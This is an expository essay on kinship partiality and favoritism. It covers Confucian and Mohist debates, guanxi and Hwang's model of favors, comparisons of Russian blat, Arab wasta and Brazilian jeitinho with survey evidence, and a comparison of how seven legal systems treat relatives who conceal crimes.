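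In February, Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops about mass deportations. He denied that Christian love is a "concentric expansion of interests" and said the true order of love is found in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger on the road.

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, whose account of the order of love Catholics cite most often, gives each side some support. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he held that people should love those closest to them more and ordinarily help them first, but should help a stranger in extreme need before their own father if his need is less urgent. He also thought the order depends on the kind of matter involved, with kin coming first in family matters and fellow citizens in civic ones. When one person is closer and another needier, he thought no general rule could settle whom to help, and he left the decision to a prudent person's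 judgment. Singer, an impartialist, quotes a different passage, in which Aquinas says that whatever a man has in superabundance is owed to the poor.

Vance's question about his children is a good reply to Godwin, but Francis hadn't claimed that parents owe all children the same. Vance and Francis disagreed over whether strangers must wait until one's own people have had enough, or whether a stranger's urgent need can outweigh closeness. Aquinas's example of the father rules out always making strangers wait.

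Governments also differ from parents. A vice president can claim that his office gives him special duties to citizens, and Goodin's account supports him, because it assigns each state the care of its own people. But Goodin applied the same reasoning to refugees. If their own state can't or won't protect them, that duty falls on all other states, and a government that sends them back to danger can't excuse itself by saying they were someone else's responsibility.

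## Graded obligation and guanxi in Chinese social ethics

More than two thousand years before Godwin's fire example, Chinese philosophers were debating what people owe their kin. Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his fourth-century BCE follower Mencius thought obligations were graded. A person owes something to everyone, but most to his parents, less to other relatives and least to strangers. Their rivals the Mohists, followers of Mozi, blamed partiality for most of the world's troubles. The modern debate is largely about three short passages in which a relative has done wrong.

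### The sheep, the murderer and the bad brother

In Analects 13.18, the Duke of She tells Confucius about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that upright people where he lives are different, because fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in doing so. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, translates the verb rendered here as "cover up" as "does not disclose", which makes the claim much weaker. A son can keep quiet about a theft without hiding the sheep or lying to its owner.

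Confucius gives no reason, but Confucian ideas about the family suggest one. In *Do filial values corrupt?*, Sarkissian explains that, on this view, children learn respect, conscientiousness and kindness at home, and a failure there is hard to correct later. A son who reports his father for stealing a sheep damages the attachment that taught him to care about anyone. *The Case of the Upright Man in the Analects* (2023) distinguishes five kinds of argument for Confucius's position and highlights two, from goodness and from social utility. An argument from utility might be that when children inform on their parents, the harm to family trust outweighs the benefit of returning stolen sheep to neighbors.

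Tao Ying asked Mencius what would happen if the father of Shun, a legendary sage king, committed murder. In the Chinese Text Project's translation of *Jin Xin I*, Mencius answers that the minister of justice would simply arrest the father. Shun could not forbid it, because the minister had received the law from a proper source. Instead, Shun would give up the kingdom as if it were a worn-out sandal, secretly carry his father away on his back, and live happily by the sea.

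Mencius distinguishes what a king may do from what a son may do. A king can't suspend the law for his father, because the law doesn't belong to him, but a son can't stand by while the state punishes his father. Shun therefore gives up the throne before he helps his father. The manager in the cousin's case separated her roles in a similar way, though in her case nobody had been killed. Mencius mentions neither the victim's family nor the subjects who lose a good king.

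The third passage concerns Shun's brother Xiang, who had repeatedly tried to kill him. When Shun became king, he made Xiang prince of Youbi. In *Wan Zhang I* (Chinese Text Project), Mencius's student Wan Zhang objects that Shun had banished, imprisoned or executed four other wrongdoers, yet gave the worst of all a princedom. He asks what crime the people of Youbi had committed to deserve Xiang.

Mencius replies that a good man doesn't store up anger against his brother, and that loving him means wanting him to be rich and honored. If Shun had been king while his brother Xiang remained a commoner, nobody could have said that Shun loved him. Mencius adds that Xiang had no power in Youbi, because Shun appointed an officer to govern it and pass on the revenue. This second answer addresses the fear that Xiang would oppress the people there, but it doesn't explain why they should pay for his upkeep.

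### Mozi's case for impartial care

Mozi, who was active in the late fifth and early fourth centuries BCE, judged partiality by its results. In *Universal Love II* (Chinese Text Project), he lists the calamities of wars between states, great houses seizing power from one another, individuals injuring one another, and fathers and sons lacking affection and filial piety. In *Universal Love III* (Chinese Text Project), he traces such calamities to people who hate and injure others. He argues that these people are partial, so partiality causes the calamities and is wrong. He reasons that if rulers cared about other states as they do about their own, none would attack another.

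This argument shows at most that people who injure others are partial. People can be partial without injuring anyone, as when a mother feeds her own child first. The Mohists have a better case against the combined effects of many people's partiality. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Mozi* (2022) explains that they expected people who favor their families to seek government posts and stipends for them at the community's expense, which leads to factions and conflict. They also condemned a son who helps his father break the law.

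In Mozi's second argument, a man leaving on a dangerous journey must entrust his parents, wife and children to someone. According to the passage quoted in *Episode 27 of This Is the Way*, even a critic of impartiality would choose an impartial person, so he condemns in words what he prefers in practice. But Mozi's partial man won't feed a hungry friend, and the traveler's best choice might be a loyal friend who is partial to him. The argument works better for public office, since a litigant who doesn't know the judge has good reason to want an impartial one.

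Mozi also appealed to filial piety. A devoted son wants other people to treat his parents well, and they are more likely to do so if he treats theirs well first. Like the partial parents in Parfit's dilemma, he has a reason to be generous only as long as others return his help. The argument doesn't require him to care about all parents equally.

Mencius objected that impartial care has no foundation in human feeling. The Mohist Yi Zhi held that people should love everyone without distinction, beginning with their parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi believed that people could love a neighbor's child as much as a brother's, and accused him of giving morality two roots when Heaven gives each thing only one. He seems to have meant that concern for strangers grows out of love for one's family, so equal care would need some other source. This is a serious objection to Mohism as an account of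 moral psychology, but people might first learn to care at home and still come to think, as Singer does, that everyone's interests count equally.

The Mohists also wanted people to be filial, so the schools disagreed less about parents than their slogans suggest. *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue* describes an objection to the Mohists' attempt to combine inclusive care with filial piety. They treat being filial mainly as benefiting one's father and not harming him, and Loy answers that filial piety is more than that.

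### Whether the passages license corruption

In papers published from 2003 onward, the Chinese philosopher Liu Qingping argued that the three passages encourage corruption. He doesn't object to partiality as such. In *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?* (Liu 2009), he says that he might save his drowning mother before a stranger, but wouldn't trample the stranger to reach her. He thinks love of kin becomes wrong when it deprives other people of something they deserve, and that it does so in all three passages, because each relative gains something he doesn't deserve at someone else's expense. By praising such acts, he argues, Confucians encourage officials to do the same.

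Some of Liu's critics defend the son in the sheep case by pointing out that the penalty was probably severe, such as the loss of a hand or foot. That would explain his silence, but it would also give a stranger a reason to keep quiet, so it doesn't show that kinship matters. Others say that the son has a duty to remonstrate with his father and needs to stay on good terms with him to do it. Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames give the example of parents who take a shoplifting child back to the shop to put things right. Liu accepts this solution but points out that the parents conceal nothing.

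The reply about remonstration succeeds if "does not disclose" is the right translation and the owner gets his sheep back. In that case, the son protects his father from the state without making a poor family bear the loss. But as Sarkissian points out, remonstrating with a parent can be difficult and achieve nothing, and a son who fails to persuade his father has helped him keep the sheep.

In the murder case, defenders emphasize that Shun doesn't interfere with the law and gives up the throne. The charge of official corruption fails because he doesn't use his office to protect his father. But he still helps a killer escape. Bryan Van Norden, a philosopher who defends Mencius, thinks relatives may do this if the murderer is no longer dangerous. Liu compares Shun to a Chinese official who resigns and takes his guilty father to live in America, and asks whether defenders would feel the same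 if the victim had been their own parent. Defenders can't answer him by appealing to filial love, since the victim's son loves his father too.

Another way to defend Mencius is to deny that he approved of the escape. *What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?* describes one reading on which Shun acts correctly as both son and emperor, and another on which even a sage is sometimes overcome by emotion and does wrong. On the second reading, the passage does not endorse the escape. But Mencius describes Shun as cheerful for the rest of his life, which would be strange if Mencius thought Shun had done wrong.

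Liu is right that Shun committed nepotism by making his brother Xiang a prince. Having an officer govern in Xiang's place limited the damage but did not make the appointment fair. Liu points out that the people of Youbi still paid for Xiang's wealth. He would not have objected if Xiang had been competent, and he agrees with a critic, Ni Peimin, that Shun could have given his brother a decent living without a princedom. That would have satisfied the demands of brotherly love, unless those demands include high office.

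The Chinese philosopher Guo Qiyong gave the fullest defense of the tradition. His *More Than For The Sake of Defense* (2009) argues that love of family is not opposed to universal benevolence, because it is where people begin to practice it. Guo adds that Confucians used the idea of mutual concealment to resist the Legalists, who wanted strict state control and punished people for their relatives' crimes. A state that makes children denounce their parents, he argues, has removed one of the few places where people are safe from it.

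That is a good argument for letting a son stay silent, and many legal systems protect some relatives from having to testify. Yang (2024), in *Reframing the issue in 13.18 of the analects of Confucius*, similarly reads the sheep case as a way for the state to balance the social interests it wants to protect. But a family needs protection from the state because the state is powerful, and in the Youbi case one relative holds that power. Guo himself observes that people accept the sheep case more easily than the two about Shun, who holds power in both. His argument doesn't justify giving public posts to relatives, and he says he strongly opposes protecting relatives unjustly in the name of filial piety.

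Liu also claims that filial values cause corruption in Chinese society. Interpreting Mencius cannot settle this causal claim. Sarkissian reviewed studies comparing perceived corruption across countries with Hofstede's cultural scores. A study of 37 countries found more perceived corruption where people accepted inequalities of power and where they prized assertiveness and wealth, but no significant relationship with collectivism. Two further studies, of 47 and 50 countries, also found no effect of collectivism, but a study of 42 countries did. China scores high on all three measures. Taiwan and South Korea, which share its Confucian heritage, are about as collectivist but score much lower on the other two.

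These results count against a simple link between loyalty to one's group and corruption. Liu's claim remains unproven, but the results are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because none of the studies measured filial piety. Sarkissian treats acceptance of inequality as a stand-in for the deferential side of filial piety. If that is right, the link between accepting inequality and corruption gives Liu some support. Enke's finding that firms in countries with tight ancestral kinship give more management jobs to relatives also fits Liu's claim, though a private firm that hires a nephew isn't necessarily corrupt.

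### Fei Xiaotong's ripples

The Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong described how people's relationships were arranged rather than what people ought to do. In *From the Soil* (1947), he compared Western society to straw tied into bundles, because each person belongs to definite groups, such as a church or a club, and everyone knows who is a member. He compared Chinese society to the ripples from a stone thrown into water, in which each person stands at the center of his own circles and his duties weaken as the circles widen. Fei called this Chinese pattern the "differential mode of association".

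No two people have the same social circles, because even brothers have different friends and in-laws. Circles also grow with power, so a rich family may treat a whole village as its own, while a poor family's circle includes only a few neighbors. The Chinese word for family can mean just a man's wife and children or everyone he wants to include.

Because the circles have no fixed edge, people draw the boundary between private and public in different places, each just outside the circle they care about. A man who neglects his lineage to help his household can say that he is serving the public, because the household is a group and he is only one of its members. The rest of the lineage will consider him selfish. If he then favors the lineage over the country, his relatives will praise his public spirit, and the country's other citizens will call him corrupt.

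Fei knew people who denounced corruption but covered it up when their own fathers were corrupt. They didn't feel inconsistent, he thought, because they had to know who someone was to them before they could decide which standard applied. He illustrated this with stories about Shun, and thought the one about the princedom of Shun's brother showed it more clearly than the one about his father's escape.

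Fei based this contrast on observation and reading, not measurement. The money survey, in which China came last, partly supports it. But people in nearly every country favored relatives most, so Fei's ripples are hardly unique to China. His idea of a moving boundary is more distinctive, but the survey can't test it, because everyone splitting the $1,000 can see that the money is for private use.

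### How Hwang's model handles a request

Guanxi, a personal tie that carries expectations of mutual help, connects people in different circles. The Taiwanese psychologist Kwang-kuo Hwang modeled how such ties affect decisions in *Face and Favor* (1987). In his model, a petitioner asks for something that an allocator controls, and the allocator first considers what guanxi they have. An expressive tie, such as that between close relatives, exists for affection and security. An instrumental tie, such as that between a driver and a passenger, exists only to get something done. A mixed tie has some of both and typically joins neighbors, colleagues, classmates or people from the same town.

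The allocator gives to family according to need and deals with strangers according to equity, meaning that each side should get a fair return for what it gives. In mixed ties he follows renqing, the feeling and the debt of favor between people connected by guanxi.

Suppose Lin manages a hospital office and can choose whom to hire for a clerical job. Zhou, a former classmate, asks Lin to hire his son.

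| How Lin sees Zhou | Rule | What Lin asks himself | What refusing costs him |
|---|---|---|---|
| As close as a brother (expressive) | Need | Does the boy need this job, and can I get it for him? | A family quarrel and lasting guilt |
| A classmate he meets at reunions (mixed) | Renqing | What do I owe Zhou, and what might I need from him later? | Zhou loses face, and other classmates call Lin heartless |
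| A name he barely remembers (instrumental) | Equity | What does Zhou offer, and is it worth it? | Very little |

In the first case, Lin tries to help even if Zhou can never repay him. If the son can't do the work, Lin should still respond to his need, perhaps by paying for a training course. In the third case, Lin can tell Zhou that the son should apply like anyone else, and neither Lin nor Zhou will think much about it afterward.

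The second case is the difficult one, and Hwang called it the dilemma of renqing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that helping would take Lin 4 units of effort and risk, and that he expects favors worth 3 in return. Helping leaves him 1 unit worse off, so he would refuse a stranger. But refusing Zhou would leave him 2 units worse off in lost friendship and reputation, so he helps. If the hospital starts to audit appointments and the effort and risk rise to 6, helping leaves him 3 units worse off and he does better to refuse. He may also say he'll look into it and then do nothing, which lets Zhou save face.

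Zhou can try to change the classification before he asks. If Lin hardly remembers him, he can arrange a dinner with other classmates, send a gift at New Year, or find a mutual friend. Hwang thought people could in this way turn an instrumental tie into a mixed one, but could rarely enter the circle of family.

The model explains well why Lin might appoint someone without wanting to, but its account of fairness is much less developed. Equity here governs the exchange between Lin and Zhou, so a stranger who offers enough money might satisfy it. It doesn't require Lin to choose the best candidate. The model leaves the other applicants out of Lin's calculation unless one of them also has guanxi with him, and it includes his duty to the hospital, his principal, only as a risk of getting caught.

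### Friendship, favors and bribes

Most guanxi has nothing to do with jobs. The anthropologist Yunxiang Yan studied gifts in Xiajia, a village in northeastern China, for *The Flow of Gifts* (1996). Families there kept lists of what each guest had given at weddings, funerals and other ceremonies, so that they could return a gift of suitable value when the guest held one. Villagers saw this as part of being a decent person, and thought that someone who never gave had failed to understand renqing. They distinguished these gifts from those meant to secure a particular favor. They also gave to officials who didn't return the gifts.

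The anthropologist Mayfair Yang described the instrumental side of guanxi in *Gifts, Favors, and Banquets* (1994), which draws on fieldwork in Beijing in the 1980s. The state then controlled housing, jobs and many scarce goods, and people used gifts, meals and old acquaintances to get them. They called this skill the art of guanxi. Yang argued that it gave ordinary people some protection from the power of officials. People with few contacts got much less protection, since they still had to wait for whatever was left.

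Yang and others think that outsiders who equate guanxi with bribery misunderstand it. A foreign manager who sees every dinner as a payoff, for example, will misjudge many ordinary friendships. A bribe buys a particular act, and the parties need never meet again. A guanxi gift has no stated price, the return may come years later and in another form, and demanding it too quickly causes offence. Often neither side holds an office that could be corrupted.

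But the same manners can make a bribe easier to offer. Ling Li, a legal scholar, argued in *Performing Bribery in China* (2011) that people use the etiquette of guanxi to make a corrupt exchange feel like friendship, which lowers the moral barrier for both sides. Sincere affection for Zhou doesn't settle whether Lin's favor is corrupt either, since the job isn't Lin's to give.

In *Bringing Strong Ties Back In* (1997), the sociologist Yanjie Bian studied how people got jobs, using a 1988 survey of 1,008 people in Tianjin, where the state still assigned most jobs. American research had found that acquaintances were often more useful than close friends because they knew about different vacancies. In Tianjin, people relied more on strong ties because they needed influence over an official, who took a risk by helping. Many didn't know the official and went through someone close to both sides.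 They tended to get better jobs than those who asked a helper directly. Bian's findings fit Hwang's account of renqing, because the official was repaying the go-between and might owe the applicant nothing.

### Whether guanxi is declining

If people needed guanxi mainly because the state rationed so much, markets should have made it less important. In *The Declining Significance of Guanxi in China's Economic Transition* (1998), the American sociologist Doug Guthrie argued that they had. He interviewed managers of industrial firms in Shanghai in the mid-1990s, and many told him that price, quality and the law now mattered more than connections. He distinguished guanxi itself, which he expected to survive, from its use to get around official procedures.

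Yang replied in *The Resilience of Guanxi and Its New Deployments* (2002) that the uses of guanxi had changed. People no longer needed a friend in a shop to buy a bicycle, but entrepreneurs needed friends in government to get land, loans and licenses. She also doubted that managers would tell a foreign interviewer about practices they knew to be improper. This objection is strong, especially for large Shanghai firms, whose managers had reason to look modern. But it doesn't show that guanxi had grown, and Yang and her opponent were partly describing different sectors. Bian later agreed with Yang in *The Prevalence and the Increasing Significance of Guanxi* (2018), arguing from surveys of job-seekers that people relied on guanxi more as competition increased while the rules remained uncertain.

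Studies of official records don't depend on what people will admit, and they show that the same kind of tie can help or hurt a candidate. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi et al., 2018) found that a hometown tie to a member of the selection committee raised a scientist's chance of election to one of China's national academies by 39 percent. But *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (Fisman, Shi et al., 2020) found that sharing a hometown or college with a sitting member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, lowered a candidate's chance of joining it by 5 to 9 percentage points. Rivalry within factions may explain this. A shared hometown or college is also only a possible basis for guanxi, and it doesn't show that two people have ever helped each other.

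Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which began in late 2012, made favors much riskier. Chen and Kung (2019), in *Busting the "Princelings"*, found that firms with ties to Politburo members had paid 55 to 60 percent less than other buyers for land sold by local governments, and that the discount shrank by about 43 percent in provinces that central inspectors visited. Fang, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Anticorruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation*, found that after the campaign began, research subsidies depended more on how well firms had innovated and less on the kind of spending that often hides bribes.

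Both results concern firms seeking public money or land, where there are records and inspectors check. They are good evidence that enforcement reduced favoritism in those areas, but little evidence about whether an official would help a classmate's son get a clerical job. They also don't show that officials came to feel less obliged to their friends. Diplomats in New York started paying for parking once the city could take their license plates, and Lin refuses Zhou when audits make helping too risky, though he owes Zhou as much as before.

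## Favor networks in Russia, the Arab world and Brazil compared

Lin's dilemma also arises in many other countries. A favor network is a set of personal ties through which people obtain goods, jobs or decisions outside the official procedure. *Guanxi and Wasta* (Hutchings, 2026), a review of two decades of research, lists studies of such networks in China, the Arab countries, Russia, South Korea, Latin America, South Asia and southern Africa. The networks follow different rules about whom people may ask for favors and what they owe afterward. Blat in Russia, wasta in the Arab world and jeitinho in Brazil differ enough to show which of those rules matter.

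### Boots, a ministry post and a late form

Galina manages a shoe shop in a Soviet town around 1980. When a delivery of winter boots arrives, she keeps a pair under the counter for Viktor, who works at the hospital, and he pays the ordinary state price. The next spring her mother needs an operation, and Viktor finds her a bed, though neither he nor Galina mentions the boots.

Russians called this blat, a word from criminal slang. The sociologist Alena Ledeneva gave a full account of it in *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), and her *Informal Practices in Changing Societies* (2003) describes what people exchanged as "favors of access". Galina gives Viktor the chance to buy boots that belong to the state, not to her. People used blat, for themselves and for friends, to get food, clothes, holidays, train tickets, maternity care, school places, jobs and funerals. Factories had their own version.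 Directors paid a *tolkach*, or "pusher", to break the economy's rules for the factory and obtain supplies that the official plan had failed to deliver.

Wasta is an Arabic word for both intercession and the person who intercedes. For example, Rania, a graduate in Amman, applies for a post at a ministry. Her uncle, a retired senior officer, calls the head of the department, who once served under him, and she gets the job. In their book *Wasta* (1993), Robert Cunningham and Yasin Sarayrah distinguished this kind of intercession from an older form in which a respected man settles a quarrel between two families. The older form can benefit both families, but Rania's uncle puts the other applicants at a disadvantage by helping her.

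Brazilians call a way around a rule a *jeitinho*, or "little way". In Rio de Janeiro, for example, Paulo reaches a registry office just after closing time with a photocopy missing. He apologizes, makes the clerk laugh, and explains that he will lose a new job if he doesn't have the certificate by morning. She stamps the form, though they have never met and probably won't meet again. The anthropologist Lívia Barbosa, in *O jeitinho brasileiro* (1992), placed the jeitinho between a favor, which creates a debt, and corruption, which involves material gain. Another Brazilian anthropologist, Roberto DaMatta, wrote about the phrase "Do you know who you're talking to?", which people of high rank use to demand to be let off a rule. Paulo instead asks the clerk to see him as an ordinary person in trouble.

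| | Blat | Wasta | Jeitinho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a tie exist beforehand? | Yes, though a friend of a friend will do | Yes, usually through family, tribe or a patron | No |
| Is a return expected, and when? | Yes, but later, in another form and perhaps through someone else | Often, as loyalty, support or a later favor | Usually only thanks |
| Does rank matter? | Less than control of something scarce | Yes, because the intermediary needs influence | Little, and pulling rank can spoil the appeal |
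| Whose resources are given away? | Mostly the state's | The employer's or the state's | The office's time, or the protection the rule gives others |
| How openly do people admit to it? | Readily about others, reluctantly about themselves | They complain about it openly and still use it | Often with a mixture of pride and embarrassment |

The table describes typical cases, and people in all three places also use practices listed in the other columns. For example, a Brazilian with a cousin at the registry may well call the cousin instead of trying to charm the clerk.

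Jeitinho is also the least particularist of the three. If the clerk would stamp a late form for anyone in as much trouble as Paulo, his relation to her makes no difference, and she is following her own universalist rule instead of the office's. In Parsons's scheme, she has acted on her feelings in a role that calls for neutrality, which is different from favoring people she has ties to. But she may also respond more warmly to people who talk as she does, and then a stranger's accent can help him get a favor, much as kinship does in Amman.

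### How a favor passes for friendship

Blat began because goods were scarce. If shops had had enough boots for everyone, no one would have needed a favor to get a pair. Wasta and jeitinho can also start from a shortage, or from bureaucratic obstacles such as a permit that takes four months or an office that closes at three. People whose jobs give them access to the goods or the official stamp can then help others get them, without being rich or owning anything themselves. Soviet doctors, hairdressers and shop assistants were all well placed to do this.

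The favors then make the shortage worse for everyone else. Suppose 30 families want refrigerators and a shop receives 10, so each family has a 33 percent chance of getting one. If the manager keeps 4 for her contacts, the other 26 families compete for 6, and their chance falls to 23 percent. If she keeps 8, the remaining 22 families have a 9 percent chance. As more people use connections, those without them are at a greater disadvantage, so even someone who disapproves of blat has more reason to cultivate it. Ledeneva quotes a 1940 letter in which a citizen of Novgorod complained that "to have no blat is equal to having no civil rights".

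People who control access to scarce goods also have little reason to want the shortage to end. In a lecture published in Baltic Worlds as *Economies of favors or corrupt societies* (2014), Ledeneva argues that officials and shop staff who controlled access helped to prolong the shortages that the planners had created. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because a manager who is popular for being able to find boots has no motive to campaign for a better supply of them.

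If Viktor had handed Galina a voucher for a hospital bed across the counter, both would have seen a trade. Because months passed between the two favors, each saw only a kindness. Ledeneva takes this idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that the interval between a gift and its return lets people experience the exchange as generous. He called this misrecognition. A go-between strengthens the effect. If Galina keeps the boots for Viktor because her friend Olga asked her to, Galina is helping Olga and Olga is helping Viktor, so neither woman seems to be acting for herself.

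Ledeneva found that Russians saw their own dealings as help and other people's as blat. When she asked about blat in the 1990s, people smiled knowingly, and nearly all asked why she had come to them. She learned to ask first about how things worked in general, or about neighbors and the past, and personal stories followed. She thinks China differs because most observers there, like the participants, see a guanxi gift as proper conduct, although some disapprove of it.

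Self-deception is only part of the explanation. Viktor also knows things about his own case that a neighbor doesn't, such as how long he queued the winter before and how worn his daughter's boots are. Blat mostly supplied modest things that people were supposed to be able to get anyway. But the neighbor's daughter may have worn boots too, and Viktor is unlikely to find out. Having a good reason to want the boots doesn't by itself justify getting them before someone who wants them as badly.

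In the lecture, Ledeneva offers a simple test, which is to ask whose resources the help comes from. It is friendship if Galina lends Viktor her own money, but a favor of access if she lets him have the state's boots, however fond she is of him. The test works well for Rania's job, which belongs to neither her uncle nor the department head. It was harder to apply in the Soviet Union, where the state owned nearly everything and people joked that "public" meant partly theirs.

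### Do other countries recognize the stories?

Each of these words is reputed to be untranslatable. In *How distinctive are indigenous ways of achieving influence* (2012), the British psychologist Peter Smith, Huang and colleagues tested how distinctive the practices are. Students in Brazil, China, Lebanon and the United Kingdom rated three stories from each of the four countries without being told where the stories came from. The British stories were about "pulling strings", as when a father asks a friend at a newspaper to find his daughter a summer placement.

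In the companion study, *Are indigenous approaches to achieving influence in business organizations distinctive*, Smith, Torres and colleagues asked managers in five nations to rate stories of guanxi, wasta, jeitinho, pulling strings and *svyazi*, the Russian word for connections. The managers judged both the stories from their own country and some from elsewhere to be representative of local practice. Many stories seemed more typical to managers in other countries than to managers in the country where the stories originated.

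This is a useful corrective to books that treat guanxi or jeitinho as the key to a national character. A manager who reads an unlabeled story and thinks "that happens here" can't be responding to a famous word. Hiding the practices' names was therefore the studies' main strength, but a short story without them may also lose what makes a practice distinctive. Rania's uncle and the British father both make a telephone call, but Rania's relatives might regard a refusal as a betrayal, while the father's friend can probably say that there are no places this year. The ratings show that people recognize the act, but not that it is equally common everywhere or that refusing has the same consequences.

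### What money changed in Russia

After 1991, Russians with money could buy consumer goods such as boots in shops, so they largely stopped using favors to get them. By the mid-1990s, younger people were telling Ledeneva that the word blat was out of date. But money had become scarce, so people used their connections to get it.

Privatization also changed officials' incentives. Under the old system, an official controlled access to state property and expected to keep that control, so a contact's future gratitude was worth having. Privatization allowed him to help someone take the property itself, but only once, so he wanted immediate payment or a share in the business. A member of the Russian parliament's anti-corruption committee told Ledeneva in 1996 that people who arranged things through acquaintances would hint at the price or state it outright. The payment might be school fees for the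 official's children or a "business" trip abroad.

These favors were larger, and Ledeneva argues that fewer people benefited from them. An export license is worth more than a pair of boots, and few people are in a position to ask for one. She later called blat a "weapon of the weak" and the networks around Vladimir Putin's government a "weapon of the strong", according to Baltic Worlds. But she also cites a Russian poll of January 2001 in which 29 percent of respondents said they had solved problems through friends, relatives or helpful specialists, about three times the share who had gone through purely official channels. Russians still used contacts to get a son into university or to get a cheaper operation, alongside the newer deals among officials and businessmen.

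### What Arab surveys find about jobs

People in the Arab world worry about wasta mainly because of work. In 2018 the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, asked people how often employment is obtained through wasta, based on recent cases they knew of. According to *Wasta and Democratic Attitudes in the Middle East* (2024), 59.7 percent of those who answered said "often" and 6.9 percent said "never". Arab News reports that in Iraq 95 percent thought wasta was needed often or sometimes to find a job, which is close to the regional figure of about 93 percent implied for the same two answers.

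People report less wasta when the question is about themselves. The first Arab Barometer, in 2007, asked respondents whether they had used it in the previous five years, and *Wasta and Democratic Attitudes in the Middle East* notes that the rates were lower than in 2018, when the question was not about their own use. This fits Ledeneva's account of Russians. But the questions were asked eleven years apart, and the difference may not mean that people lied about their own conduct, since one notorious appointment can persuade a whole town that jobs go to the well connected.

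Survey results on wasta also depend on how the question is worded. Transparency International's *Wasta* reports that over 60 percent of young people in the region agreed that knowing someone in a high position is critical to getting a job. But when Gallup asked Arab youth to name the main obstacle to finding work, only about 18 percent named wasta, according to the World Bank's *Wasta Once Again Hampering Arab Youth Chances for a Dignified Life*. The most common answer was a lack of good jobs. Both results can be true, because connections decide who gets good jobs when there are few of them, but abolishing wasta wouldn't create more.

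Arab Barometer's *Wave VIII Jordan Report*, part of its 2023–2024 survey wave, found that Jordanians had become less likely to say there was corruption in national institutions. This may not mean that they saw less wasta, because someone who sees an uncle's phone call to help a relative as ordinary decency won't count it as corruption.

### Who gains when rules are bad

People who defend favors say that they make bad rules livable. A Soviet mother who obeyed every rule might have had no winter boots for her child, and a Jordanian with a stalled passport application may have nobody to complain to except a cousin in parliament. The surveys partly support this view. Most people in the region who had used wasta for public services told Transparency International that they would not have received what they needed without it, while less than half said they had wanted better service. Many of them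 were probably right, although they were guessing about what would have happened and had a motive to guess in their own favor.

Blat could also slightly narrow the gap between Party officials, who had special shops and clinics, and ordinary people, such as a nurse who knew a butcher. Ledeneva adds that widows and divorced women often had to rely on blat because they dealt with the outside world alone. It would be unfair to call them corrupt while treating the special shops as merely official.

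But this defense covers both favors that everyone with a cousin to ask can share and favors that always deprive someone else. When the cousin in parliament gets a delayed passport issued, its holder receives something he was entitled to, and nobody loses unless the office puts other files aside to deal with his. When Rania's uncle gets her the ministry post, another applicant, who may have been better qualified, goes without it. People who lose out this way usually never learn why.

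The public may lose too. In a 2014 survey, between 60 and 90 percent of Jordanians rated wasta essential for obtaining a government job. The Jordan Times' *Jordanians see wasta as essential to obtain gov’t jobs* quotes the World Bank's conclusion that agencies are therefore often not staffed by people motivated to provide good services. This is plausible, although the survey measured beliefs about appointments, not how appointees perform. The belief itself does harm if it discourages good candidates without connections from applying.

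Favors can also help a bad rule survive, because the people best able to get it changed are often those with the most influential friends, and they have already found a way around it. But people without such friends may become angry enough to demand a different system. The 2024 study of wasta found that its spread made citizens less satisfied with their governments and more interested in democracy, though people who already dislike a government may also be quicker to notice favoritism. In Iraq, where nearly 40 percent of young people were unemployed, patronage and nepotism were among the main grievances in the mass protests of 2019.

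Paulo's late form is the easiest favor to defend, because accepting it takes only a few minutes of the clerk's time away from the other applicants. But any good reason she has to accept it applies equally to a man who arrives just as late and is too shy to ask. Keeping the office open an hour longer would help both men.

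## What the law lets family members conceal

Wasta and blat work around official rules, but many countries write an exception for relatives into the law itself. These laws treat staying silent in court, withholding information from the police, hiding the offender and lying under oath differently. For example, a wife may have the right to stay silent in court but still go to prison for lying under oath.

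Markel, Collins and Leib, in *Criminal Justice and the Challenge of Family Ties* (2007), contrast two American families. In 1996, David Kaczynski noticed that his brother Ted's old writings resembled the manifesto of a terrorist known as the Unabomber, and he gave investigators Ted's name. He believed they had promised not to seek the death penalty, but the Attorney General sought it anyway. Ted later pleaded guilty to charges that carried a life sentence. A year after David's discovery, police in Maryland suspected Samuel Sheinbein, a high school senior, of murder. According to prosecutors, his father Sol, a lawyer, brought him his passport and a ticket to Israel and drove him to the airport. Sol explained, "I am first of all a father and only after that a citizen". Israel refused to extradite Samuel, who pleaded guilty there and was sentenced to 24 years in prison.

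### Four questions in seven legal systems

The table summarizes the general rules in late 2026. Each country defines "relative" differently.

| | Must a relative testify? | Must a relative report a crime? | Is it a crime to hide a relative? | Is it a crime to lie for a relative under oath? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In federal courts, a spouse may refuse; other relatives must testify | No general duty | Yes under federal law, but some states exempt relatives | Yes |
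| England and Wales | A spouse or civil partner may usually refuse to testify for the prosecution; other relatives must testify | No general duty, but there is one for terrorism | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | No, as far as uncles and nieces | Only certain grave crimes that someone can still prevent, with a partial exemption for relatives | No | Yes, but the court may reduce the sentence |
| France | Yes, but close relatives don't take the oath at trial | Close relatives are exempt, except for crimes against minors | No, for close relatives and partners | Yes, but the trial rule keeps most relatives from swearing |
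| Italy | No, unless the relative made the complaint or the crime harmed the family | Only crimes against the state that carry a life sentence | No, if hiding him was necessary to save him from serious harm to his liberty or honor | Yes, with a narrow excuse on the same ground |
| Japan | A relative may refuse to give incriminating answers | No | Yes, but the court may waive punishment | Yes |
| China | Yes, but a court can't force a spouse, parent or child to attend the trial | The law states a duty, but few people face a penalty for ignoring it | Yes | Yes |

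The seven systems differ most over hiding an offender and least over lying in court. Germany's Criminal Code exempts relatives who help an offender escape punishment (section 258). Under section 157, a relative who lies in court is guilty, but the judge may reduce the sentence, or waive it if the witness wasn't under oath. Article 384 of Italy's Penal Code excuses both acts when they are necessary to save a close relative. But a relative doesn't need to lie if the judge has warned him that he can refuse to testify, and Italy's highest court has held that he can't use the excuse for false testimony in that case.

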